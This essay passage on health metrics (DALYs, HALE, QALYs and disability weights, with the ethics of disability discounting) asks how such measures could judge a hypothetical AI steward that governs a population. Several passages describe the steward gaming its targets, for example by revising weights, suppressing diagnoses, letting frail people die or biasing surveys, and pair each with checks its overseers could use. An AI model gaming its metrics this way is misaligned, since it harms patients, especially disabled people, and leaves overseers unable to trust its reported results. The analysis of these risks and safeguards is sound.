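Ock and colleagues valued the GBD's 220 health states in South Korea with four methods and showed that the scale depends on the method even within one country. The share of conditions with weights under 0.4 was 30% when respondents only compared pairs of states, with "full health" and "being dead" among them, and 98.6% when the researchers used the population health equivalence question to fix the scale. It was 22.3% with ratings from 0 to 100, and 85% with the standard gamble, which asks people what risk of death they would take for a cure. The GBD's share was 85.5%. A mild infection had a weight of 0.005 in the GBD and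 at least 0.111 by every Korean method. All four sets of Korean weights still correlated with the GBD's, at 0.57 to 0.80.

Disability weights sometimes agree better for severe illnesses. The recent paper *Deriving disability weights for the Netherlands* gives a severe acute infection a weight of 0.213, almost the same as the GBD's 0.210, but gives treated HIV 0.106, twice the GBD's 0.053. People seem to broadly agree on which conditions are worse than others, and much of the disagreement seems to be about how far each one lies from full health and from death. DALY totals depend on those distances because they add illness to death on a single scale.

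A steward that could choose or revise the weights could therefore improve its figures without treating anyone. Its overseers could guard against this by fixing the weights in advance and recalculating its results with several published sets. If the measured burden of illness falls with the GBD's weights and with all four Korean sets, the improvement does not come from the choice of weights. Avoided deaths don't need this check, because years of life lost are calculated without disability weights.

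### Whether disability is a loss of health

Disabled people and their allies have objected to the DALY on moral grounds since the 1990s. Arnesen and Nord (1999), in *The value of DALY life*, argued that it presupposes that disabled people's lives are worth less than other lives and makes disabled people less entitled to treatment that would save them. They were writing about the 1996 weights, and the person trade-off method supports their argument. Suppose an expert believes that a year of life is worth as much to a blind person as to a sighted one. If she has to choose between giving an extra year of life to 1,000 healthy people or to some number of blind people, she will say that 1,000 blind people balance 1,000 healthy ones, which implies a weight of 0 for blindness. But the other form of the question, which is about curing blind people, must give the same weight, and there a weight of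 0 means that curing any number of them is worth nothing. She can say that curing blindness is worthwhile only if she values blind people's lives less.

Most people would agree that blind people's lives are worth as much as anyone's and that curing blindness is good. The two forms of the question deal with different issues, and Arnesen and Nord concluded that weights made by forcing the answers to agree were basically artefacts. They also pointed out that researchers first developed the person trade-off to bring concerns for fairness into valuation, as a correction to *The value of DALY life* (2000) makes clear. The GBD instead used it to measure the severity of illness.

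The GBD says its weights now measure only health. Turner and colleagues summarize them as reflecting the public's judgment of how healthy a state is, not the person's worth, quality of life or social standing. The new numbers support this. Blindness and infertility can change a life profoundly without making anyone sick. When researchers asked only who was healthier, the weight for blindness fell by two thirds and the weight for infertility by more than nine tenths. Weights that measured people's worth or happiness would hardly have fallen so far.

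The defence that disability weights only measure health holds when DALYs are used as an indicator, but it fails when they become a target. Suppose a steward can rescue only one of two people, each with 40 years left to live, and one of them is blind. Rescuing the sighted person averts 40 DALYs. Rescuing the blind person averts 40 years of life lost but adds 40 × 0.195 = 7.8 years lived with disability, so the net gain is 32.2 DALYs. A steward with orders to minimise DALYs would save the sighted person every time. None of the survey's respondents said that a blind person's life is worth less, but the rule has that effect. Turner and colleagues acknowledge this concern about quality-adjusted life years and say that it applies to DALYs too. Anand and Hanson had already shown that it is inequitable to distribute resources by minimising total DALYs.

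Disability scholars also object that disability weights ignore people's surroundings. Many of them separate impairment, such as legs that do not work, from disability, which they see as the result of stairs, employers and laws that take no account of the impairment. On this view, a single worldwide weight for paraplegia leaves out most of what makes it hard to live with. *Asymmetries of Poverty* makes a similar complaint about tropical diseases. It argues that the DALY's designers deliberately avoided the patient's perspective, and so left out local context and undervalued diseases of the poor. Turner and colleagues observe that blindness may be a heavier burden in a poor country than in a rich one.

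The argument for uniform weights is that they make countries comparable. If the weight for blindness depended on local conditions, the same number of blind people would produce a different number of DALYs in each country, and the figures would reflect town planning as well as eye disease. But the GBD's weights already reflect some of people's circumstances. They are far lower for treated paraplegia than for untreated paraplegia, and they distinguish treated from untreated amputations. It is hard to see why they should take account of an artificial leg but not a ramp or a lift.

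The omission of people's surroundings may be the most serious of these problems for judging a steward. A country's DALYs would barely change if its steward made every station, school and workplace accessible, or if it let the ramps crumble and dismissed the sign-language interpreters. Weights based on disabled people's own reports would reflect some of this. In *Disability weights based on patient-reported data from a multinational injury cohort*, Gabbe, Lyons and colleagues (2016) built a set of weights from questionnaires that 29,770 injured people filled in about their own health. But people often adapt to a lasting condition, so such weights can understate a real loss.

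### Healthy life expectancy

Healthy life expectancy applies the same weights to a life table. Daniel Sullivan, an American health statistician, published the method in 1971. His version counted each person as either disabled or not and left out the years that disabled people lived. Statisticians who calculate HALE deduct part of each year instead, in proportion to the average loss of health at that age:

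1. They take the number of years lived at each age from the life table. In the earlier example, 79,320 people-years were lived at age 65.
2. They estimate the average health loss at that age from the number of people with each condition and its weight. Suppose it is 0.2 at age 65.
3. They multiply the years lived by one minus that loss, which leaves 79,320 × 0.8 = 63,456 healthy years.
4. They add up the healthy years at all ages and divide by the 100,000 newborns.

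If L(x) is the number of years lived at age x, D(x) the average health loss at that age and l(0) the number of newborns, then HALE is the sum over all ages of L(x) × (1 − D(x)), divided by l(0). Some people have several conditions at once, and adding up their weights could take the loss above 1, so researchers usually multiply the fractions of full health that each condition would leave on its own. Someone with conditions of weight 0.5 and 0.6 keeps 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2 of full health, a loss of 0.8.

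Suppose everybody in a society lives to 80 with an average health loss of 0.1 throughout. HALE is 80 × 0.9 = 72, which is 8 years less than life expectancy. Then the steward's doctors find a way to keep people alive for ten more years in very poor health, with a disability weight of 0.6. Each of those years adds 0.4 of a healthy year. Life expectancy rises to 90 and HALE to 76, so the gap between them widens from 8 years to 14, or from a tenth of life expectancy to about a sixth.

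Whether the steward has done well depends on whether people want those ten years, which HALE cannot show. No disability weight is higher than 1, so an extra year can never lower HALE, however bad it is. Ten more years at a weight of 0.95 would still add half a year to HALE. A steward whose target was HALE would therefore always have some reason to prolong a painful death against the patient's wishes. Quality-adjusted life years differ because their quality weights can be negative for states that people judge to be worse than death.

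The steward could also reach 76 without any new medicine. If researchers halved the average weight from 0.1 to 0.05, HALE would be 80 × 0.95 = 76, though nobody's life would have changed. HALE also depends on how many ill people the record-keepers find. Deaths are hard to hide, but a government that closed its mental health clinics would soon have fewer diagnoses of depression. Health records are sometimes poor even without tampering. Abdi and colleagues cite an analysis of Nigerian maternal health records in which two reporting systems agreed hardly more often than chance would predict. Household surveys that ask people about their health are a safeguard, provided somebody other than the steward runs them.

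### Do longer lives bring more years of illness?

As people began to live longer, researchers disagreed about how healthy the extra years would be. In the 1970s the American psychiatrist Ernest Gruenberg warned that medicine was keeping sick people alive without curing them, so longer lives would mean more years of disease, an outcome known as the expansion of morbidity. In 1980 James Fries, a doctor at Stanford, predicted that prevention would delay disability by more than it delayed death, shortening the period of illness at the end of life. He called this the compression of morbidity. Kenneth Manton, a demographer, took a middle position, predicting that chronic illness would become more common but less disabling.

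Hay, Nam and colleagues (2026), in *Global, regional, and national trends in the morbidity gap*, tested these predictions with GBD figures for 204 countries and territories. Their morbidity gap is life expectancy minus HALE. Between 1990 and 2023, world life expectancy rose from 64.6 to 73.8 years and HALE from 55.9 to 63.1. The gap therefore widened from 8.8 to 10.7 years, and it widened in all but one of the countries and territories. The unhealthy share of life also rose, from 13.6% to 14.5%. So neither Fries's original prediction nor the milder version, in which only the unhealthy share of life shrinks, held over this period. The gap in WHO's estimates for 2023, given earlier, is very similar, at 10.5 years.

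Life expectancy rose by about nine years and HALE by about seven, so even with expansion, nearly four fifths of the gain was healthy life. The share was only two fifths in the example of ten extra years at a weight of 0.6. The world's recent record is much better, though it falls short of what Fries hoped for.

The wider gap comes mainly from conditions that rarely kill. Back pain and other disorders of muscles and bones, depression and anxiety, hearing loss, falls, and a mixed group of other chronic diseases make up 57.4% of it. The gap widened throughout adult life, not just in its last few years. Part of the reason is that fewer people now die of infections, so more live long enough to develop these conditions. According to *Public health round-up*, noncommunicable diseases caused 58% of deaths in 2000 and 74% in 2023.

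The gap between life expectancy and healthy life expectancy (HALE) is much less certain than life expectancy itself. Hay and colleagues put life expectancy in 2023 between 73.6 and 74.1 years with 95% probability, but HALE between 60.2 and 65.6, and the gap between 8.2 and 13.7. They are more certain about the change in the gap since 1990, which they put between 1.3 and 2.6 years, because much of the error affects the estimates for both years alike. For a few countries, such as Ukraine and Tajikistan, even the direction of the change is uncertain.

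Hay and colleagues recommend judging health systems by whether years of poor health fall as well as by whether deaths fall. This is sound advice as long as both measures are used together. During the pandemic, the global gap between life expectancy and healthy life expectancy (HALE) narrowed slightly, from 10.4 years in 2020 to 10.3 in 2021, because life expectancy fell even more than HALE. An AI whose only target was to narrow this gap could succeed by letting frail people die.

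A wider gap between life expectancy and healthy life expectancy is weak evidence against any particular ruler. The gap has widened under democracies and dictatorships alike, and it is widest in the most developed countries, at 12.7 years in the high-income group, largely because people there live longest. If life expectancy rose under an AI steward while the gap shrank, that would be a more unusual achievement, because it would require progress against back pain, depression and deafness, which a government cannot achieve simply by keeping people alive. Overseers would still need to check that the steward had not changed the disability weights, stopped looking for illness or neglected the sickest people.

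## QALYs and who judges the quality of a life

A quality-adjusted life year (QALY) is a year of life multiplied by a quality weight, which is 1 for full health and 0 for being dead. Ten years at a weight of 0.7 make 7 QALYs, the same as seven years in full health. According to Turner and colleagues, researchers developed the term in the early 1970s. In 1977, economists first proposed using it to compare the costs and benefits of treatments, and it is now the usual measure for that purpose in rich countries.

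QALYs count the health people have and DALYs count the health they have lost, so a government that does well raises the first and lowers the second. The two use weights that measure different things, so a quality weight of 0.7 can't simply be read as a disability weight of 0.3. Disability weights now measure only lost health, while quality weights measure how strongly people want to avoid a condition. Infertility therefore has a low disability weight, even though an infertile woman might give up years of her life to have a child. Researchers also normally take quality weights from people in the country concerned, whereas the GBD uses one worldwide set of disability weights.

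Statisticians can combine quality weights with a life table to get quality-adjusted life expectancy, just as they use disability weights to get healthy life expectancy. Turner and colleagues cite a study in England in which life expectancy at birth was 83.33 years for women and 79.67 for men, but quality-adjusted life expectancy was almost identical, at 68.24 years for women and 68.21 for men. The average year of life had a weight of about 0.82 for women and about 0.86 for men, which cancelled out nearly all of the women's advantage.

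Multiplying years by a quality weight makes sense only if someone who would give up 3 years out of 10 to escape a condition would also give up 6 out of 20. People must also be indifferent between one extra year of life for certain and a 50% chance of two extra years, and studies consistently find that they aren't. Adding up QALYs across a population further assumes that ten people gaining one QALY each matters exactly as much as one person gaining ten. A government's total can therefore rise while some of its people get much worse care.

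### How researchers find the weights

In a time trade-off, an interviewer describes a state of health and offers a choice between living in it for 10 years before dying and living in full health for a shorter time before dying. The interviewer varies the shorter time until the respondent finds the two lives equally good. If that happens at 7 years, the state's weight is 7 ÷ 10 = 0.7.

The standard gamble uses a risk of dying in place of lost years. The respondent chooses between 10 certain years in the state and a treatment that gives 10 years in full health with probability p and otherwise kills them at once. The weight is the p at which they find the two options equally good, so a p of 85% gives a weight of 0.85. The same person could easily give the same condition 0.7 in a time trade-off and 0.85 in a standard gamble, because people who dislike gambling with their lives accept only small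 risks. Turner and colleagues mention this risk aversion as one proposed explanation for a persistent gap between the two methods.

Both interviews are slow, so most studies of treatments use a questionnaire instead. The best known is the EQ-5D, from the non-profit EuroQol foundation. Patients report how much trouble they have with mobility, self-care, usual activities, pain or discomfort, and anxiety or depression. The original version allows three answers to each question, which makes 243 possible states of health. The version released in 2009 allows five answers, from no problems to extreme problems, which makes 3,125 states.

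A formula called a value set then turns each combination of answers into a weight. Researchers derive it from interviews with the general public in one country. In most QALY estimates, therefore, patients describe their own health, and members of the public, most of whom have never had the illness, decide what such a life is worth.

The weights in the newest UK value set depend on modelling and exclusions as well as on interviews. *A UK value set for the EQ-5D-5L* (Rowen, Mukuria and colleagues, 2026) reports time trade-off interviews with 1,200 adults, nearly all by video call. Each adult valued 10 health states, according to *A United Kingdom Value Set for the EQ-5D-5L*, a summary from ISPOR, the professional society for health economics. Together they valued 102 of the 3,125 states, and the researchers estimated the rest with a statistical model. The researchers left out answers that respondents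 said they would reconsider. Compared with the public in the 1990s, these respondents put more weight on anxiety or depression and on being able to carry on with usual activities.

### States that people judge worse than death

Some respondents would rather die at once than spend 10 years in the state the interviewer describes. An ordinary time trade-off cannot measure how bad they think it is, because nobody can have less than zero years in full health. For these states, interviewers commonly ask how many years in full health would be as good as 10 years in full health followed by 10 in the bad state. If the answer is 4, the respondent would give up 6 healthy years to avoid the 10 bad ones, and the weight is (4 − 10) ÷ 10 = −0.6.

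The lowest weight in the new UK set, for extreme problems in all five areas, is −0.567, close to the −0.594 of the 1990s set. The share of states with weights below zero, meaning worse than death, has varied much more. It was over a third in the 1990s set. Devlin, Shah and colleagues (2018), in *Valuing health-related quality of life*, derived a set for England in which it was only 5.1%, and the lowest weight was −0.285. The health agency that would have used the 2018 set rejected it because independent checks had raised concerns about its data and modelling. So whether a patient counts as better or worse off than dead can depend on the survey methods.

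This matters if an AI steward has QALYs as its target. Ten years in the worst state under the new UK set count as −5.67 QALYs, so the total rises if the patient dies, even if they want to live. Healthy life expectancy had the opposite fault, because any extra year raises it, however painful. Neither measure takes account of what the particular patient wants. "The QALY is ableist", an article in Schneider's *Towards a Pluralistic Conception of Value in Health*, particularly criticises the ethical implications of states worse than death. A defender can reply that an ordinary health service asks patients for consent before it stops treating them. That is a good safeguard, but it comes from the law and from doctors, and a steward that pursued only the total would have a reason to weaken it.

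### More QALYs without better health

The National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE) decides which medicines the National Health Service in England should pay for, relying heavily on the cost of each extra QALY. Until 2026, it used quality-of-life weights based on interviews from 1993. NICE (2026) argued that these were out of date because the population, medicine and public awareness of health had changed. It adopted new ones on 27 August 2026 (Lamb, 2026, *NICE has updated how it values quality of life*).

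To predict the effect, Biz, Hernández Alava and Wailoo (2026), in *Switching From EQ-5D-3L to EQ-5D-5L in England*, went back to 39 decisions that NICE had already made. They obtained the economic models behind those decisions, converted each of the old weights into its likely equivalent under the new set, and left the other figures in the models alone. The patients, the drugs and the trial results were the same as before. NICE summarises the median changes as follows:

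| Type of medicine | Decisions | Extra QALYs from the medicine | Cost per extra QALY |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cancer | 17 | +13.7% | −12.0% |
| Other conditions, extends life | 11 | +9.6% | −8.8% |
| Other conditions, does not extend life | 11 | −37.0% | +58.8% |

Almost all the weights went up under the new set, and the weights for severe illness went up most. As a result, extending life with a severe illness adds more QALYs than before, and curing the illness adds fewer. Suppose severe eczema had a weight of 0.5 under an old set and treated eczema 0.8, and a new set gives them 0.65 and 0.85. Ten years of treatment used to add 10 × 0.3 = 3 QALYs and now adds 10 × 0.2 = 2. A cancer drug that gives someone two more years at the same weight as severe eczema used to add 1 QALY and now adds 1.3.

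Biz and colleagues also found that the old and new weights rank some health states in a different order. A patient who moves between two such states can be getting better according to the old weights and worse according to the new ones, based on the same questionnaire answers. An overseer and a steward could therefore disagree about whether people's health had improved, even if both used an official value set.

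The population's total rises too, because the converted weights for the general public were higher than the old ones, especially at older ages. If the average weight for English men went from 0.856 to 0.88, their quality-adjusted life expectancy would increase from 68.2 years to 70.1 without anyone living longer or feeling better. The pandemic reduced global life expectancy by about the same amount between 2019 and 2021.

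NICE had good reasons to update the weights, and the researchers had outsiders check the data at several points. NICE's published equality assessment, *Modular update* (2026), accepts that the change is likely to have a "disproportionate adverse impact" on some disabled people, including people with multiple sclerosis, because treatments that relieve a condition without extending life will look like worse value. NICE expects the effect on access to be small. Many of the QALY gains in this group were tiny, so a modest price cut could bring the cost per QALY back down. Lamb, who writes for the trade body of the British pharmaceutical industry, reports that the trade body's review of 71 appraisals found that patients could lose some medicines or get restricted access to them. The industry earns more if NICE loosens its rules, but it and NICE agree on the direction of the effect.

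NICE will not reopen old decisions just because the weights have changed, so anyone comparing QALYs from before and after 2026 will have to recalculate one set using the other's weights, as with DALYs. An AI that governed for decades would go through several such updates.

### Harris's double jeopardy objection

Two people of the same age will die without an operation, and a hospital can operate on only one of them. With it, either would live another 20 years. One would be in full health, and the other has a long-standing disability with a weight of 0.7 that the operation won't affect. Saving the first adds 20 × 1 = 20 QALYs, and saving the second adds 20 × 0.7 = 14. As with DALYs, a hospital that chose patients only to maximize total QALYs would always let the disabled person die.

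The British philosopher John Harris called this double jeopardy in his 1987 article "QALYfying the Value of Life". The disabled person has already had one misfortune, and because of it the hospital inflicts another, much worse one. Harris held that the value of a life lies in the person's own wish to keep it, which a disabled person can have as strongly as anyone. People who want to go on living therefore have an equal claim to be saved, however good the life ahead of them looks to others.

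Peter Singer and three colleagues defended QALYs in a 1995 article on double jeopardy. They asked what self-interested people would choose if they did not yet know whether they would be disabled. Someone with an equal chance of being either patient expects ½ × 20 = 10 QALYs if the hospital saves the healthy patient and ½ × 14 = 7 if it saves the disabled one, and so would choose a rule that favours the healthy. On this view, the rule is fair because everyone would have agreed to it beforehand.

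That argument depends on the weight given to life with the disability. If that life is as good as any other to the person living it, the second figure is also 10, and the chooser has no reason to prefer either rule. The argument also assumes that people behind the veil care only about their expected total. They might accept a slightly lower total to avoid belonging to a group that every hospital puts last.

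Harris's principle that only the wish to live counts is also hard to accept as it stands. It implies that a hospital should be just as willing to save someone with a month to live as someone with 20 years. Most people think the number of years matters, and if it does, it is not obvious why their quality never should. But everyone, including the patient, would agree that a month is a smaller benefit than 20 years, whereas perhaps only people who don't use a wheelchair think 20 years in one is a smaller benefit than 20 years without one.

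Defenders also point out that agencies such as NICE judge medicines for whole groups of patients and don't choose between individuals. For common diseases, they are right. A cancer drug's value depends on the average patient, so a disabled patient usually gets it on the same terms as everyone else. But when a disease itself causes the disability, as with Duchenne muscular dystrophy, everyone who needs the life-extending drug has a low weight, and each year it adds counts for less. ISPOR's *New Study Sheds Light on QALY and Disability Debate* (2026) announced research that found no evidence that QALYs inherently disadvantage disabled people. Evidence about past decisions can show that the problem is rare in practice, but 20 added years at a weight of 0.7 still count as only 14 QALYs. An AI steward that ranked individual patients by QALYs would make this kind of calculation every day.

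### Equal-value life years and the QALY trap

The obvious fix is to count added years equally for everyone. Since 2018, the Institute for Clinical and Economic Review, an American non-profit that assesses drug prices, has published such a measure, the equal value life year, alongside ordinary QALYs. It gives every year of life that a treatment adds the same weight, based on the average health of the general public, whatever the patient's disability. If we set that weight to 1 for simplicity, saving either patient in the hospital now counts as 20.

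But if a life counts as 20 QALYs with or without the disability, curing the disability seems to add 20 − 20 = 0 QALYs, which nobody who wants a cure would accept. So either disabled people's lives count for less when a hospital decides whom to save, or treatments for their disability count for nothing. The American doctor Peter Ubel and other researchers have called this dilemma the QALY trap.

The equal value life year avoids the worst of the trap by counting each added year as 1, whatever the patient's disability, while still counting quality gains in years the patient would have lived anyway. If someone with a weight of 0.7 is in no danger and will live another 20 years, a cure still adds 20 × 0.3 = 6. The difficulty returns when one treatment both extends life and improves its quality. Suppose drug A saves a patient's life for 20 years but leaves the disability, and drug B saves the patient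 for the same 20 years and cures it. Both count as 20, so the measure gives no reason to pay more for drug B. Yet a hospital that gave drug A and then a separate cure the next day would record 20 + 6 = 26. The total depends on how doctors package the treatment, and an AI steward rewarded for raising it would learn to save people first and cure them later.

The trap arises because a single number has to measure both how much better off a person would be without a condition and how strong a claim the person has to be saved. Most people would say that a cure for paralysis is worth a lot and that paralysed people have the same claim to rescue as everyone else. No single weight can express both judgments. The institute reports ordinary QALYs and equal-value life years side by side, which shows decision-makers when the two measures differ but leaves the choice to them.

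NICE instead multiplies QALYs by 1.2 or 1.7 for conditions that take away a large part of the healthy life patients would otherwise have had. This directs more money to severe illness, which helps many disabled people. But it does not solve the hospital's problem, because both patients would get the same multiplier. Both would die without the operation and lose about the same amount compared with the general population. At 1.7, the figures become 34 and 23.8, so the healthy patient still gets priority.

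### What the law allows

American law restricts QALYs more than English practice does. In 1992 the federal government rejected Oregon's plan to ration treatment for poor patients because it judged that the ranking of treatments undervalued disabled people's lives. The Affordable Care Act of 2010 bars Medicare, the federal insurance programme for older and disabled people, from using a cost per QALY, or a similar measure "that discounts the value of a life because of an individual's disability", as a threshold for coverage or payment. The same ban applies to the research institute that the Act set up. When Congress let Medicare negotiate drug prices in 2022, it also forbade officials to use comparative research in ways that treat extending a disabled, elderly or terminally ill person's life as less valuable.

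These laws left out much of American health care, including the Medicaid programmes that states run for people on low incomes. In May 2024 the Department of Health and Human Services issued a rule under Section 504 of the Rehabilitation Act, which prohibits disability discrimination by anyone who receives federal money. Under the rule, which took effect in July 2024, hospitals, state programmes and other recipients may not deny someone care, or offer it on worse terms, by using a measure that discounts the value of extending life on the basis of disability. The rule doesn't ban QALYs by name or stop academics from calculating them. For example, a state that used QALYs to compare two migraine drugs that don't affect how long people live would not be discounting the value of extending anyone's life.

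Texas and 16 other states sued over the rule in September 2024, objecting mainly to its language on gender dysphoria and on care outside institutions. In December 2025 the department proposed an amendment that also concerned gender dysphoria and would not change the provision on measuring value. In February 2024 the House of Representatives narrowly passed a bill to ban QALYs across federal health programmes, but the Senate did not take it up.

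England has kept QALYs and raised the amount it will pay for each one. NICE's annual report for 2025–26 gives the new standard threshold as £25,000 to £35,000 per QALY and says that NICE recommends 91% of the medicines it evaluates. NICE expects the higher threshold to allow it to recommend three to five more medicines or new uses each year. *NHS patients get faster access to medicines under new pilots* (2026), a government announcement from July, reported nine extra approvals since April and linked further reforms to a pharmaceutical agreement with the United States. Disabled people in England rely on general equality law and the judgment of NICE's committees, which can relax the usual threshold for treatments that reduce health inequalities and can accept other questionnaires where the EQ-5D works badly.

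A steward under the American rule could not legally let the disabled patient die on the grounds that 14 QALYs is less than 20. But a government with too few operating theatres still has to choose whom to save, and the rule provides no other way to choose.

### Why patients rate their own lives higher

The figure of 0.7 came from the public, and disabled people often disagree with it. Gary Albrecht and Patrick Devlieger interviewed 153 disabled people for their 1999 article "The Disability Paradox", and 54.3% of those with serious and persistent disabilities described their quality of life as good or excellent, though their lives looked undesirable to many outsiders. Those who were satisfied spoke of a balance between body, mind and spirit and of good relationships, while those who weren't often mentioned pain, fatigue and a loss of control over their bodies.

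Later, Jason Riis, George Loewenstein and colleagues (2005) measured patients' moods more directly. They gave handheld computers to 49 dialysis patients and 49 healthy people, who recorded their mood several times a day for a week. The patients were about as happy as the healthy people, who had expected dialysis to make them far less happy. Turner and colleagues cite a likely reason from the psychologist Daniel Kahneman, which is that healthy people who imagine paraplegia think about becoming paralysed, while people who have lived with it for years spend most of the day thinking about other things.

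Not every study finds this gap. A 2006 meta-analysis by Dolders and colleagues found no significant difference between patients' values and the public's, though one by Peeters and Stiggelbout in 2010 found that patients' values were higher. Studies that follow the same people over time suggest that people adapt only partly to disability. Andrew Oswald and Nattavudh Powdthavee (2008) used an annual British household survey to estimate that people regained about half of the life satisfaction they lost after a moderate disability and about a third after a severe one. Richard Lucas (2007) found hardly any recovery in similar British and German surveys.

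Letting patients set the weights can remove most of the discrimination, but it also lowers the measured benefit of a cure. If the disabled patient in the hospital rates her own life at 0.9, saving her counts as 18 QALYs instead of 14, but the cure adds only 20 × 0.1 = 2 QALYs instead of 6. Patients who cope well would make treating their own condition seem less valuable, which is a milder form of the QALY trap. NICE and many other agencies compromise by having patients describe their health and the public value it.

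### Adaptation and lowered expectations

A patient's rating can rise for two different reasons. Someone who loses the use of their legs may learn to use a wheelchair, take up work they enjoy and grow closer to friends. Their life has improved since the accident, so the higher rating is accurate. Another patient may give a higher rating because they have stopped hoping for anything better. Sen argued that people who have been poor or oppressed for a long time learn to take pleasure in small mercies and to want only what seems possible, so their satisfaction shows little about how well they live. Philosophers call such wishes adaptive preferences.

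Sen cites a 1944 survey near Calcutta, taken the year after the great famine in Bengal, that asked widows and widowers about their health. Of the widowers, 48.5% said they were ill or in indifferent health, compared with 2.5% of the widows, though widows in India were generally more deprived at the time. Sen later compared Indian states and found that people in Kerala, who lived longest, reported far more illness than people in Bihar, who died much younger. People who have seen doctors and gone to school know more about what could be wrong with them and expect better health.

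The idea of adaptive preferences is easy to abuse. The philosopher Elizabeth Barnes has argued that applying it to disabled people lets outsiders dismiss their testimony, by treating complaints as proof that their lives are bad and satisfaction as a sign that they have adapted. To avoid this, researchers need evidence besides the rating. They can ask people what they are able to do, such as leave the house alone or see a doctor within a week. They can also check whether people keep the same opinion once they know the alternatives and could have them. A wheelchair user who has lived with and without a disability, knows about the available treatments and still rates her life at 0.9 is far more credible than a widow who has never seen a doctor.

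Even people who have lived both with and without a condition can misjudge it. Dylan Smith and colleagues (2006) compared patients who had a colostomy, an opening in the belly through which the bowel empties into a bag, with patients whose colostomies had been reversed. In time trade-offs, the former patients rated life with a colostomy lower than the current patients did, and about as low as the public did. The researchers suspected that the former patients were misremembering. If so, nobody in the study had a clear view of both lives.

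People who depend on an AI steward for income, medicine and housing would be closer to the widows' position than to the wheelchair user's. Some would fear that complaining could harm them, particularly if the steward ran the survey. Others would have grown up under it and known no other life. The EQ-5D is vulnerable to this because it asks about problems with a person's *usual* activities. Someone who has given up work, travel and seeing friends, and now usually watches television, can truthfully report no problems. If researchers interviewed the public again to update the value set after 30 years of the steward's rule, the new weights would also reflect what people had come to expect from it, just as the UK's new weights differ from those of the 1990s.

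High ratings from such people would therefore be weak evidence that a steward governs well, because resigned people would give them as well as contented ones. Low ratings would be more informative, because people who criticise a ruler they depend on are probably reporting something real. If many of them rated their health poorly while their official QALYs rose, overseers should look into it. Overseers could also interview people who had left for places the steward did not control, since they could speak freely and compare their old lives with their new ones.

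## Health compared with the other things that make a life good

Suppose every problem with the health measures were solved, so that registrars recorded every death, survey respondents agreed on the weights, and patients described their health freely and accurately. The resulting figure would measure how long and how healthily people live, but not whether they have friends, find meaning in their work or faith, can move or marry as they choose, or have any say in how they are governed.

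Health does depend partly on these things. In 2010 the psychologist Julianne Holt-Lunstad and two colleagues combined 148 studies, with about 309,000 participants, and found that people with stronger social relationships had about 50% higher odds of surviving the period studied. If an AI steward left its people lonely, more of them would probably die. But a steward with good enough medicine could treat the high blood pressure that comes with loneliness, and the death rate would fall even if people stayed just as lonely.

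### Health, well-being and capabilities

Health is how well a person's body and mind work. Well-being is how well a life goes for the person living it, and philosophers disagree about what that consists of. Hedonists say it is pleasure and the absence of pain. Others say it is getting what one wants, and others say it is having certain goods, such as friendship, knowledge and achievement, that improve a life whether or not the person wants them. Health helps on all of these views, but it isn't enough on any of them, because a person in perfect health can still be unhappy, fail to get what they want, or have no friends.

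Capabilities are what a person is able to do and be. The idea comes from Sen. *A Capability Approach to AI Ethics* (Ratti and Graves, 2025) explains it by comparing a person who is fasting with one who is starving. Both go without food, so they are alike in their functionings, which are what a person actually does or is. But only the person fasting could eat, and that freedom makes their lives very different.

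Health, well-being and capabilities could diverge under an AI steward. Suppose it predicts people's choices perfectly and assigns each person the job, home and spouse they would have picked. Their health is the same as if they had chosen, and their well-being might be too, at least for a hedonist, but their capabilities have shrunk to a single option each. Anyone who thinks these people have lost something important believes that a good life includes more than good results.

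Ratti and Graves mainly follow the philosopher Martha Nussbaum, who lists ten central capabilities, including health, thought and imagination, relationships with others, and control over one's surroundings. She holds that a government must secure a minimum of each for everyone, though Ratti and Graves note that she leaves unclear how high that minimum is. On their reading, no government can remove any of the ten without violating human dignity. This rules out the kind of trade a QALY total allows, in which enough extra health makes up for any loss.

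Capabilities also depend on circumstances that official records may not show. A bicycle extends what someone can do far more in the Netherlands, which has cycle paths, than in a desert. A law that keeps girls in school until 18 may achieve little in a neighbourhood that disapproves of educating them. A steward could therefore grant every freedom on paper and still leave people unable to use those freedoms.

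### Bostrom's calculation in years of life

Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, makes the fullest use of life-years in a decision about AI. He asks whether and when people should launch superintelligence, AI far more capable than any human, if the launch might kill everyone. He doesn't ask whether an AI would govern well, but he decides by multiplying years of life by their quality and comparing the totals, as would someone defending an AI steward on its health record.

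His simplest model compares launching superintelligence now with never launching it. It counts only the interests of people already alive, which philosophers call a person-affecting view. Without superintelligence, these people have about 40 years left on average, since world life expectancy is about 73 and the median age is a little over 30. He assumes that with superintelligence, medicine could keep everyone's risk of death at that of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country, about 0.07% a year. People would then live roughly 1,400 more years on average (1 ÷ 0.0007). If the launch has a probability x of killing everyone at once, it raises life expectancy when (1 − x) × 1,400 is more than 40, which is true for any x below about 97%.

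The general version adds quality. Let m0 and m1 be the yearly risk of death before and after a successful launch, and q0 and q1 the quality weights of life before and after. Life expectancy at a constant risk m is 1 ÷ m, so the model compares q0 ÷ m0 without a launch to (1 − x) × q1 ÷ m1 with one. Launching comes out ahead if

x < 1 − (q0 × m1) ÷ (q1 × m0).

If life after the launch is twice as good, the highest acceptable risk rises only from 97.1% to 98.6%. If superintelligence adds just 20 years to the 40, the highest acceptable risk falls to 33.3%. The acceptable risk therefore depends mostly on how long the new lives are.

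In Bostrom's examples, life after the launch is at least as good as it is now, but his condition allows any positive quality weights. Suppose the weight falls from 1 to 0.03, so that a person would trade ten years in that state for less than four months in full health. Then 1,400 years give 1,400 × 0.03 = 42 QALYs, while 40 years in full health give 40. By this arithmetic, people should choose 1,400 years of a life barely better than death over 40 years of full health, and should even accept a nearly 5% risk of killing everyone to get it.

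### What waiting, discounting and caution change

In later models, people can wait while safety research lowers the risk. Waiting has a cost, because about 2.5% of those alive die each year. If the risk starts at p0 and falls at a continuous rate r, the best time to launch is

t = (1 ÷ r) × ln[p0 × (m0 + r) ÷ (m0 − m1)].

With a starting risk of 50% that falls by 10% a year, r is about 0.105 and the best wait is 9.4 years. The table gives results from *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* for the same starting risk. Each row adds an assumption to those in the row above.

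| Assumptions | If the risk never falls | If the risk falls by 10% a year |
|---|---|---|
| Every year of life counts equally | Launch at once | Wait 9.4 years |
| Future years discounted at 3% a year | Never launch | Wait 11.3 years |
| Life after the launch is twice as good | Launch at once | Wait 6.7 years |
| Extra QALYs matter less to those who have many | Launch at once | Wait 8.4 years |

Discounting makes the largest difference when the risk never falls. At a discount rate of 3% a year, 1,400 years are worth about 33 years today, and 40 years are worth about 18. If the choice is between launching now and never launching, the highest acceptable risk drops from 97% to about 44%.

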